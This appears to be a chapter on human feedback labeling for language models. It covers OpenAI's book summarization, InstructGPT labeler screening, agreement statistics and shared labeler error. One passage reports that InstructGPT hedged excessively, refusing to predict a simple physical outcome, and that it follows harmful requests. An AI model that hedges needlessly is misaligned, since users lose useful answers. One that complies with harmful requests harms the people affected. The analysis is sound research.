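| 1 | about 200 | A passage from the book | 128 tokens |
| 2 | about 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from round 1 | 192 tokens |
| 3 | about 3 | Up to 8 summaries from round 2 | 384 tokens |
| 4 | 1 | The summaries from round 3 | 384 tokens |

(The paper gives no count for round 3, but 20 summaries in groups of up to 8 make three groups.) Each task also includes as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as fit, to give the model and the labeler some context. The models were versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

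Training followed the 2020 method, except that labelers rather than Reddit users wrote the summaries for the supervised step. The researchers began with passages from the start of each book and moved on to later rounds once the early summaries looked good enough.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. This text came from the book in round 1, but from round 2 on it was usually model-written summaries, which labelers had to treat as true even if they contained mistakes.

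### Coverage first, and a second labeler

Wu and colleagues employed many of the 2020 labelers and kept most of the 2020 procedure, including hourly pay and long paid preparation. They often had a second labeler write detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first labeler could reply. Labelers whose task was based on other labelers' summaries could comment on those summaries too. Researchers and labelers also frequently gave each other feedback over Slack.

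Labelers' right to reply protects them when a reviewer has misread. But as in 2020, checks by other labelers can't reveal a preference they all share. The 2021 paper also doesn't report how often labelers agreed with researchers.

The written criteria were coverage, accuracy and coherence, in that order. Coverage meant that a summary should contain everything important, and labelers were to penalize trivial details as well as omissions. A fourth criterion, abstraction, applied in later rounds and favored describing larger developments over listing events. Labelers decided how much weight to give abstraction.

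Copying sentences from a novel would do badly under these rules, because each sentence usually describes a small action, and a few of them rarely cover a passage, let alone a chapter.

Labelers had preferred longer summaries in 2020, so they were also instructed to treat each summary's length as a budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on judgments of quality, so they didn't need to correct for it. This suggests that a clear rule can remove a preference that labelers share, though they published no figures for the finding and the texts had changed too.

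The team also tried something close to the 2019 suggestion of asking labelers what was wrong with a summary. Labelers highlighted the words where a model had made an error of coverage, accuracy or coherence. Training a reward model on these highlights before training it on comparisons didn't improve it, though the researchers call the attempt very exploratory.

### Minutes per label

The 2021 project recorded how long labelers took. These are the estimates for round 1, in minutes:

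| Task | Reading the passage | Writing or choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one summary | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Make one comparison | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Make three comparisons on one passage, time for each | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

In practice the three comparisons took only 1.8 minutes each, perhaps because they usually covered every pair from the same three summaries. A labeler who prefers A to B and B to C hardly has to think about A and C. For the same reason, the third answer adds less information. A consistent ranking of three summaries has 6 possible outcomes, or $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, compared with 8 outcomes, or 3 bits, for three unrelated choices.

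A written summary contains far more information than a comparison, potentially thousands of bits, so it might be worth its extra cost. The researchers tested this on round 1 with the 6-billion-parameter model. They trained supervised models on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 written summaries. They then trained the 5,000-summary model further on about 5,000 comparisons, and the 10,000-summary model on about 10,000.

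The model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as the one trained on 10,000 written summaries. The model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than the one trained on 20,000 written summaries. At the times given above, 10,000 of each take about 1,400 labeler hours, about a third less than the nearly 2,200 hours for 20,000 written summaries.

Wu and colleagues conclude that once a model has learned from roughly 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, comparing summaries is a much better use of labeler time than writing more of them. Stiennon and colleagues had considered this test too expensive the year before. The test covers only short passages and the smaller model. Because the same trained labelers both wrote and compared summaries, it shows which task to give them but not whether they should spend longer on each comparison.

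### Forty books read in full

To judge the final summaries, the researchers needed people who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers, because books that new could not have been in the models' training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary of it. Each then rated the models' summaries and the other labeler's summary from 1 to 7.

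Each summary took 12 hours of reading and one hour of writing, which added up to more than 1,000 hours before anyone rated a summary. Labelers could have made about 35,000 of the quick comparisons from round 1 in that time, so having them read whole books was practical for a test but not for training.

The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. If chance agreement was 50%, that is about 0.6 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.44 for labelers on the 2020 training data. The 2021 readers knew their books well, but they may also have had easier choices. For example, a reader could reject one supervised model's summary of *Dear Edward* without having read the book. The novel is about the only survivor of a plane crash, and the summary repeats that he is famous because he "was pulled from the wreckage and survived" until it reaches the length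 limit.

The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 a little over 15% of the time. Most scored 4 or lower. Summaries written by people averaged about 6, according to OpenAI's web page about the study, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), and the model's were significantly worse on average. Training on comparisons clearly improved the larger model over its supervised version and improved the smaller one less.

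Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries from any single round. The last round produces the book summary itself, so labelers who checked this kind of text against its input apparently scored it higher than people who had read the book did. The researchers attribute the low scores to errors that build up from round to round. If each of the four rounds preserved a fact correctly 90% of the time, the fact would survive all four only 66% of the time.

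### Mistakes that one passage can't reveal

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

A careful labeler with the same passage could easily approve that summary, and additional labelers would have no better information. They would share the error because of what the task leaves out, not because of their habits or taste. One written rule told labelers to mark uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". This might have helped a little, but only if they noticed that the passage was ambiguous.

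The people who read the 40 books most often complained that the models confused characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash that her best friend, Mo, survives. In one model's summary, Mo dies in the crash but is at a wedding two paragraphs later. The readers gave the summary 1.5 for accuracy. If the summaries it was based on contained the same confusion, a labeler in the last round could have noticed the contradiction but could not have known who had died.

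Missing information is even harder to notice. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a character's resentment may grow through details too small for any chapter summary. A labeler who follows the coverage rule should penalize a summary that includes such details, because nothing in the passage shows that they will matter.

The researchers ran a small test of how much information the models dropped for this reason. They took 100 questions about books and film scripts and judged that the ordinary final summaries answered 10 of them correctly. They then repeated the whole process for each question, giving the model the question at every round, and 29 of the answers were correct. The texts and the way they were divided had not changed, so the model could have kept much of the missing information the first time, but it had no indication that anyone would need it.

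Poor summaries in the early rounds also made later judgments less reliable. Labelers rated how coherent their input was and agreed with each other less when they found it incoherent. This may be one reason training on tasks from the whole book worked no better than training on the first 11 to 14 tasks of each book. The last and most extensively trained of the large models even got worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why or rule out a bug.

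*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI systems for safety research, states that splitting up work in this way helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. It adds that the parts may be uncertain in related ways, which makes the judgments hard to combine. In the book project, a part could be harder to judge than the whole, because a phrase like "her hand" is harder to interpret in the passage than in the chapter. The uncertainties were also related, because a wrong name in round 1 can affect every summary built on it.

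Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the earlier summaries only as an aid. Labelers could then have checked the book when their input was confusing or contradictory. The researchers decided against this because the models couldn't take in enough text, the software would have been more complicated, and the labelers' task would have been somewhat harder.

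### Judging against the whole text

Later studies split the summary into small parts but let people check each part against the full source. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had three people judge summaries of science fiction stories, either with one overall score or clause by clause. The typical spread between their scores on a 100-point scale was 18.5 points with overall scores and 6.8 when they judged clause by clause. Averaging many small judgments would produce some of that improvement anyway, since random errors cancel. Closer agreement also doesn't show that the judgments were more accurate.

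Checking a summary of a whole book is slow and expensive even when the checker has already read the book. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read one or more recent novels for pleasure. Models had summarized the books piece by piece, much as in OpenAI's project, and the readers checked every claim in five summaries of each book. This took about 11 hours per book, or more than 5 minutes per claim, and cost $40 per summary.

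About half of the false claims the team analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, a reader rejected a claim about a character's admiration for a rival because no part of the book showed it, an objection that requires knowing the whole book.

Researchers can give some of the missing context to the model instead of the labeler. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) notes that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented details. Giving models relevant parts of the source during merging consistently improved the results on legal and narrative texts.

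A model that can take in a whole novel could also do the checking. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this with summaries of texts of up to about 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best single model classified 83% correctly at the longest length, though the test didn't include the most capable models of the time. When DeepSeek-v3, a weaker model, checked short segments of a summary against matching parts of the novel, its accuracy fell from 67% to 50%. GPT-5.2 stayed at about 75% with both methods.

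The segment method accepted a summary only if every segment passed, so small error rates compounded. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound segments would reject 64% of sound summaries with 20 segments.

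## Screening labelers for InstructGPT in 2022

In its next project after the book summaries, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. Its labelers had judged only summaries in the book project, but now they judged answers to almost any request a customer might type. Most of the requests that labelers saw when comparing answers came from customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models.

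Only 4.2% of these requests were for a summary. About 46% were for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives realistic examples, including "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" and "Who built the statue of liberty?" Labelers marked about 7% of the requests as containing sensitive content and about 8% as asking for an opinion.

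The researchers introduced a new screening test because, they say, the requests were wide-ranging and some were sensitive. Someone who compares summaries well may still miss an insult aimed at a group they know little about. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. These labelers wrote examples of good answers for about 13,000 training requests and ranked models' answers for about 33,000.

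### A test in four parts

The researchers wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at noticing potentially harmful outputs. Candidates took a test with four parts:

| Part | What candidates did | How the researchers scored it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked which requests and answers were sensitive | Agreement with the researchers' own marks | 75% |
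| Ranking | Ranked several model answers to a customer's request by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' own choices | 75% |
| Writing | Answered a few sensitive requests that called for nuance | Average of the researchers' ratings from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Self-assessment | Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | The researchers' judgment | None |

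"Sensitive" meant anything that could cause strong negative feelings, for example because it was toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political.

The flagging and ranking tests directly measured candidates' agreement with the researchers. The writing score also depended on the researchers' opinion, though candidates didn't have to match a preset answer. The researchers included the self-assessment because they wanted a team that could recognize sensitive content about many groups, and OpenAI couldn't legally hire people by demographic group. It is weaker evidence than the other parts, since people can be wrong about what they would notice.

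The researchers used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results, so a candidate slightly below a cutoff could still be hired. They don't report how many people took the test or what share passed.

A 75% cutoff is demanding for rankings. In 2020, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons between one model's summaries, so a typical researcher might have narrowly missed a 75% cutoff on equally hard comparisons. The same cutoff could be lenient for flagging. If a fifth of the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the researchers 80% of the time. The paper doesn't give the share of sensitive items, but the writing part would probably have caught someone who failed to recognize any.

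### Two sets of priorities

After hiring the labelers, OpenAI followed much of its 2020 procedure. Labelers went through an onboarding process, received detailed instructions for each task and asked questions in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the team small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few full-time labelers. They rewrote instructions that were confusing or inconsistent, and changed others as they got a better idea of what they wanted to measure.

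All 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do, but the training labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Much of the disagreement probably came from hard choices rather than confusion, though people can feel sure about instructions and still interpret them differently.

The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer does what the user meant, even if they worded the request poorly. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer doesn't harm people, property, institutions or the environment. These aims can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous.

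Labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models, which the researchers describe as what they really care about. Training with those same priorities would have required the researchers to decide when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. The right decision can depend on how a customer uses the output, since toxic text is harmful in a chatbot but useful for training a system to detect it.

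For the final evaluation, labelers could still choose the less truthful or less harmless answer if it was much more helpful, the difference in truthfulness or harmlessness was slight, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

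The training labels therefore followed a different standard from the one the researchers used to judge the result. This may be partly why InstructGPT usually does what the user asks even if it could cause harm, which the researchers call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When they asked for biased and offensive text, the largest InstructGPT model had an average score of 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Some of that increase would be expected from any model that follows instructions better.

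Another problem was that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. Labelers seem to have followed the researchers' instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. The researchers suspect that labelers tended to reward hedged answers and that the reward model learned this.

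As with copying in 2019, the labelers favored something reasonable in moderation, in this case caution, and the model overdid it. But this time the researchers had asked the labelers to favor it. Measuring agreement between labelers and researchers might not have revealed the problem, because both groups may have preferred the more cautious answer in each comparison.

The researchers also stopped asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to speculate about how someone would use it and couldn't answer reliably. They instead asked more specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. This is close to the 2019 suggestion of asking labelers clearer questions, although the reward model still learned from rankings.

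### Ranking four to nine answers at once

A labeler first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered the yes-or-no questions about it. The labeler then ranked all the answers to the same request from best to worst, and the researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Each request had 4 to 9 answers, and ranking that many is much faster than comparing every pair separately.

A ranking of $K$ answers yields this many pairs:

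$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 requests, so the rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. The entire 2020 summarization dataset had 64,832.

As in the book project, the pairs from one ranking contain less information than separate choices would. A ranking of nine answers without ties holds about 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for 36 unrelated choices. The pairs also overlap, because each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely and predicted new choices less well.

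They solved this by processing all the pairs from one request together. For a single request $x$, the loss is in effect the 2020 loss averaged over its pairs:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler ranked higher and $y_l$ is the other. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a request with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four. The reward model also scores each answer only once, instead of once for every pair it appears in.

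To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge most comparisons. A labeler who misunderstood a request could therefore affect up to 36 training pairs, with no second ranking to reveal the mistake.

### Higher agreement without screening

The researchers also hired a second group of labelers to test the finished models. These held-out labelers came from the same companies but didn't take the screening test, and they produced no training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the screened training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the held-out labelers 77.3 ± 1.3%.

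The paper's error bars are 95% confidence intervals, so the 4.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 2 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the passage reporting the two rates doesn't specify whether both groups judged the same material.

The agreement rates for the training and held-out labelers may well come from different kinds of comparisons. The held-out labelers made none of the training comparisons, so their rate can't come from those. The training labelers' rate might, and those comparisons were mostly between answers from supervised models, which would often have been similar in quality. The final evaluation included answers from plain GPT-3, which often failed to do the task at all. Such failures are easy to spot, so even equally skilled labelers would agree more often in the final evaluation. However, both groups took part in that evaluation, so the two rates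 could also come from similar comparisons.

A difference in material could easily explain the gap. If any two labelers agreed on 85% of easy comparisons and 70% of hard ones, regardless of group, the reported rates would result if easy comparisons made up 17% of the training labelers' material and 49% of the held-out labelers'. The 85% and 70% are invented, but agreement in 2020 varied about as much between easy and hard comparisons. Ties are a further complication, since the paper doesn't explain how it counted them, and one group may have used them more often.

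Even on identical material, the group with higher agreement could have worse judgment. For example, if each labeler in one group picks the answer the researchers prefer 84% of the time and makes mistakes independently, two of them will agree 73% of the time. If each labeler in another group picks the longer answer 87% of the time and departs from that rule independently, two of them will agree 77% of the time. But if the researchers prefer the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, each labeler in the second group will match them only 57% of the time.

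There is no evidence that the held-out labelers used such a rule. But screening could have lowered agreement in a way the researchers would have welcomed. They looked for people who could recognize sensitive content about different groups, and such people may notice different problems in the same answer.

The researchers could have judged which group chose better by labeling some of the same comparisons themselves, as they did in 2020. For 2022, they report cutoffs for labelers' agreement with researchers during screening, but not the agreement rate during the actual work.

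The InstructGPT paper compares both groups' agreement rates with the 73 ± 4% agreement between researchers in 2020, and describes the 2022 rates as quite high for such a complex task. The comparison is loose because the 2020 rate is for researchers rather than labelers, and for Reddit summaries from a single model. Its margin is one standard error, so the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 81% and includes both 2022 rates.

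### Testing the models on other labelers

OpenAI used held-out labelers to test whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the people who trained it. The held-out labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did. Labelers chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time.

Two groups can have the same overall preference and still disagree about many individual answers. InstructGPT's answers were preferred to those of a supervised version of GPT-3 about 73% of the time. If two groups each preferred InstructGPT on 73 of 100 requests, they could disagree on as many as 54 of them. The InstructGPT paper gives agreement rates within each group but not between the two.

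The result also can't show whether screening helped with sensitive requests, which was its main purpose. If about 7% of test requests were sensitive, as in the reward model's training data, opposite choices by the two groups on every sensitive request would change the win rate by at most 7 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups that had each produced about the same amount of data. They trained a reward model on data from four groups, measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. They ran the procedure with three random seeds.

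The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by labelers from the groups they had trained on, and 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by labelers from the group left out. (An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* prints these figures the other way around, probably by mistake.) Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about one-eighth smaller for the new labelers. The models had learned some preferences specific to the labelers they trained on, but most of what they learned applied to the others too.

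However, all five groups had passed the same test and learned the task from the same researchers. If the instructions or the chat room had given every labeler the same preference, the left-out group would have been easier to predict. A similar experiment in 2019 would probably have succeeded, because a reward model trained on some of the labelers would have predicted that the others preferred copied summaries. The held-out labelers were a somewhat more independent check because they hadn't been screened, but they came from the same companies and OpenAI's researchers set their task.

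### Whose taste the labelers learn

The procedure made labels more consistent and also closer to the researchers' own. Candidates had to agree with the researchers to be hired, and those hired then followed the researchers' instructions and asked them about difficult cases. An obvious objection is that a model trained this way learns the taste of a few people at one company, which is then presented as what people in general want.

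The researchers largely accept this description. They write that "we are aligning to our preferences" and, through them, to OpenAI's. They also list the influence of the labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who brought their own views, and of the customers, who decided which requests the models trained on. For most of the project, OpenAI selected those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group toward people the employees knew. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

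Of the 19 labelers who answered the survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. But the flagging test limited how much this variety could affect the work. Although the researchers wanted people who understood the sensitivities of many groups, they scored candidates against their own sense of what was sensitive. A candidate who flagged an insult that every researcher had missed would have been marked wrong.

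In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI warned that on tasks where people may disagree about good behavior, it is "likely not appropriate to use researcher labels as the 'gold standard'". They wanted members of affected groups to help set the standard and to work as labelers. Several of them also worked on InstructGPT, whose screening test used researcher labels as the standard for such tasks. The self-assessment was a partial attempt to follow the 2020 advice within the limits of employment law. It could broaden the group of people who applied the standard, but the researchers still wrote the instructions.

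In the researchers' defense, a product needs some stated standard. If a company gives labelers no guidance about a kind of answer, they will use their own preferences, and the company may not find out what those are until the model has learned them. The 2019 instructions didn't mention copying to the labelers, and the model learned to copy because they preferred it. A written standard at least gives outsiders something to criticize. It can also be limited in scope. The InstructGPT researchers say they aimed to show that a model can learn a specific group's preferences for a specific application, and they consider it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

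This is a good reason to have a standard and train people to apply it, but it doesn't establish that the researchers should choose its content. For most of the work that hardly matters, because few people would object if OpenAI's staff decided that a summary shouldn't include invented facts or that an answer shouldn't ramble. The case for letting researchers decide is weaker when a request asks for opinions or moral judgments, since a labeler who disagrees with the researchers hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A project could consult a wider group on those requests and use agreement with researchers as its test on the rest.

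The researchers also published less of their standard than this defense suggests. The instructions in the paper are for the final evaluations, in which labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Labelers used a different order of priorities when they produced the training data. The paper leaves out the researchers' answers in the chat room, which settled many of the difficult cases.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that developers could train models that adapt to the preferences of different groups, instead of using a single standard. It also notes that the average labeler's preference may be a poor guide for text that particularly affects a minority, and suggests giving more weight to labelers from that minority. But developers first have to know where labelers disagree, which requires several people to judge the same answers, and only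 one labeler judged most InstructGPT comparisons.

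## What more labels can and cannot correct

In both 2020 and 2022, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons. Asking several labelers and taking the majority choice could protect against one person's bad judgment, but whether it does depends on why labelers make mistakes.

Suppose one of two summaries is better by the researchers' standard, each labeler picks it 60% of the time, and the labelers' mistakes are independent. A majority of three labelers is then right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Mistakes like these are random errors, which tend to cancel out because they differ from labeler to labeler.

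Now suppose that 60% of labelers take the same shortcut, such as picking whichever summary is copied, and that it leads them to the worse summary, while the other 40% choose correctly. The majority vote of three labelers is then wrong 65% of the time, and that of 101 labelers about 98% of the time. Pooling more labels makes the wrong answer more likely here because the mistake is a shared error, a departure from the researchers' standard that many labelers have in common.

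### How a reward model averages its labels

A reward model pools labels even when each comparison has only one, because it learns from thousands of similar comparisons. If 60% of labelers prefer the copied summary in a certain kind of comparison, the loss is lowest when the copied summary scores $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, higher. The researchers wanted the copied summary to score lower, but collecting more of these labels would only make the estimate of that 0.41-point difference more precise.

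Random error weakens a preference without reversing it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a labeler who judges a comparison carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If careful labelers choose summary A with probability $p$, the expected share of all labels that go to A is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Carelessness moves this share toward one half but never past it. For close choices, the sampling error with $n$ labels is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so a project can make up for a smaller $\eta$ by buying labels in proportion to $1/\eta^2$. A label from someone who is careful half the time is worth about a quarter of a label from someone who is always careful. Raising $\eta$ from 0.5 to 0.7 helps about as much as doubling the number of labels. If errors are random, a buyer can therefore compare the price of more careful labeling with the price of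 more labels, but no number of extra labels can make up for an error that labelers share.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction for errors that depend on the conditions in which people label. It argues that neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random mislabeling, but that errors consistently in one direction survive training. It also cites evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset doesn't reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

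A shift from an even split to 53% in favor of one kind of summary corresponds to a score difference of only 0.12. But training the policy to raise the score can amplify that difference. Under the formula for ideal training from Ziegler and colleagues, with the 2020 penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, it could multiply the odds of the favored kind over the other by up to about 11.

### A test for shared error

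Agreement rates can help show which kind of error a project has. Suppose labelers and researchers all aim at one standard. On any comparison, a researcher finds the answer that fits the standard with probability $s_R$ and otherwise picks at random, and a labeler finds it with probability $s_L$. Two people agree for a reason other than luck only if both find the answer. The chance-corrected agreement rates are therefore

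$$c_{RR} = s_R^2, \qquad c_{LL} = s_L^2, \qquad c_{RL} = s_R\, s_L = \sqrt{c_{RR}\, c_{LL}}$$

where $RR$ stands for two researchers, $LL$ for two labelers and $RL$ for one of each. The same square root appeared earlier as a ceiling on agreement between the two groups in 2020. If all errors are random, agreement should reach the ceiling. If labelers share a preference that researchers lack, it should fall below, because the labelers then agree with each other partly for reasons that don't apply to researchers.

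OpenAI's papers don't include this test, so the predictions below are a new calculation from their published rates. For Reddit summaries in 2019, chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 between researchers and 0.28 between labelers. The square root of their product is 0.37, which corresponds to an agreement rate of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.37$, or about 52%.

| Labels | Two researchers | Two labelers | Researcher and labeler, predicted | Researcher and labeler, observed |
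|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 61 ± 5% | 46 ± 2% | 52% | 38 ± 5% |
| Sentiment, 2019 | 62 ± 5% | 38 ± 2% | 47% | 44 ± 5% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 73 ± 4% | 72% | 72.5% | 73 ± 3% |

In 2019, labelers agreed with researchers on Reddit summaries about 14 percentage points less often than random error would predict. If the published margins are standard errors, the prediction is uncertain by about 2 points, and the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. On the sentiment task, where labelers picked the happiest of four continuations, the gap is 3 points and could easily be due to chance. This fits the earlier suggestion that labelers' disagreements about sentiment were mostly random, so the reward model could average them out.

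The 2020 labels show no gap. If the 2020 labelers had departed from the researchers' standard as much as the 2019 Reddit labelers apparently did, they would have agreed with the researchers only about 61% of the time. The observed 73% makes a departure that large very unlikely, but a shared error that lowered agreement by 5 points could have gone unnoticed.

### How far to trust the test

The test assumes that people who miss the right answer choose evenly among the options and that all comparisons are equally hard, and neither is quite true. Differences in difficulty matter mainly when labelers and researchers have trouble with different comparisons. Suppose half of the 2019 Reddit posts were long, and labelers guessed on those but found the right answer on 75% of the short ones. Two labelers would still agree about 46% of the time. Researchers who did equally well on long and short posts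 would agree with them 44% of the time, even though the labelers shared no preference. Guessing on long posts could therefore explain about half of the gap.

The 2019 result also depends on the appendix table, which the paper's main text contradicts. If the table swapped its rows for labeler pairs and researcher–labeler pairs, the Reddit labels would pass the test, with 47% predicted and 46% observed, but the sentiment labels would fail, with 52% predicted and 38% observed. The margins suggest that the table is right. It lists the smaller margin for labeler pairs, as one would expect, since five labelers but only two researchers answered each repeated query.

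For 2020, the rate of agreement among researchers comes from one model's summaries, while the other two rates cover the whole training set. Even on those summaries, labelers and researchers agreed more often than the ceiling, probably because the rates come from different mixtures of people and comparisons. The excess is about 2.4 standard errors, nearly as large as the gap in the 2019 Reddit data. The 2019 rates are less likely to have this problem because they appear to come from the same 100 queries for each task.

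A gap between labelers and researchers also doesn't show whose preferences are unusual. Two researchers who had worked together for months might share tastes that no one else has. And if labelers and researchers make the same mistake, as they may have done with InstructGPT's hedging, comparing their labels won't reveal it.

Even so, the 2019 Reddit rates give some idea of what extra labels could have achieved. If a project pools a very large number of labelers, their random errors disappear and only their common preference remains. The pooled choice then has a chance-corrected agreement with one researcher of

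$$\frac{c_{RL}}{\sqrt{c_{LL}}} = \frac{0.17}{0.53} \approx 0.33$$

That is an agreement rate of about 50%, with a margin of about 10 points. If the labelers had made only random errors, the same pool would have matched a researcher 77% of the time, and the researcher's own random errors would have caused the other disagreements. On these estimates, unlimited labels would have raised agreement from 38% to about 50%, and closing the 27-point gap between 50% and 77% would have required different labels.

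### What larger datasets did

The 2019 study trained models on three different amounts of data. The table shows how often labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels.

| The 60,000-label model against | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| A model trained on 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

On Reddit posts, quadrupling the labels apparently helped a lot, but the last doubling made the model worse. On news articles, the last doubling helped, but the model did no better than one trained on a quarter of the labels. Differences between single training runs seem to have been larger than any consistent effect of adding labels.

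The ROUGE scores show no clearer trend. The average score on Reddit rose from 10.1 with 15,000 labels to 11.0 and then 11.2. On news it was 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7, so the fewest labels gave the highest score. Ziegler and colleagues still report significant gains from more labels on both datasets, up to 60,000, though they acknowledge that the trend is less clear when people judge the summaries.

Even a steadier trend in the win rates would have been hard to interpret, because the judges came from the same pool of labelers who produced the training data. In their conclusion, the researchers say data quality was the limiting factor.

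An experiment without human labelers shows that more labels help even when none are mistaken. The team trained a program to recognize positive Amazon reviews, then used it in place of the labelers to choose whichever continuation it scored highest. A small policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these consistent choices to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores. A larger dataset cancels errors and also provides the many different texts the reward model needs to learn what a judge values.

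Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 study measured the effect of data volume more carefully, training reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the eightfold increase added a little over 3 points. At that rate, another point would have required nearly 60,000 more comparisons and, judging by how long the first set took, thousands more hours of labeling. But accuracy here measures how well a reward model predicted labelers' choices, so if the labelers had shared an error, a model that learned it would have scored higher.

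The final 2020 dataset had only 8% more judgments than the largest 2019 runs, although OpenAI lists "collecting more feedback data" among the ways the 2020 project went further than earlier work. Each 2020 judgment could also hold less information, because labelers chose between two summaries instead of among four. A choice between two gives at most 1 bit and one pairwise comparison, while a choice among four gives at most 2 bits and shows that one summary beats three others.

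Because some queries were repeated, the 60,000 labels from 2019 covered only about 50,000 different queries. Those still provide up to 150,000 different pairs, more than twice as many as in 2020, so a larger volume of judgments does not explain the better 2020 results.

### One label per comparison

After OpenAI trained its labelers, pooling their labels improved agreement with researchers about as much as expected if most errors were random. On training comparisons that enough labelers had judged, taking the most common choice among three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If all errors were random, it would have risen to about 79%. On summaries from the smaller supervised model, pooling at least three labels raised agreement from 78% to 84%.

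Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless collected only one label for most comparisons, because they wanted to label as many comparisons as possible. The arithmetic for random error supports their decision. The 72% agreement between labelers implies that a single labeler in 2020 found the standard's answer with probability $s_L \approx 0.66$ and otherwise guessed. For a majority of three labelers, this probability is 0.85. A label's value is proportional to the square of this probability, and $(0.85/0.66)^2$ is about 1.6. Three labels on the same comparison are therefore worth only about as much as 1.6 labels on separate comparisons.

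Having a second labeler judge the same comparison would have saved little labor over judging a new one, since each labeler has to read the post and both summaries either way. New comparisons were also easy to produce, because the posts came from Reddit and the models wrote the summaries.

Research on labeling images reached a similar conclusion. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves that, with a fixed budget, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly if workers' quality is above a threshold. Its experiments on image datasets supported this when unlabeled examples cost almost nothing. It also cites a 2014 study that found repeated labels useful only when quality is below a threshold.

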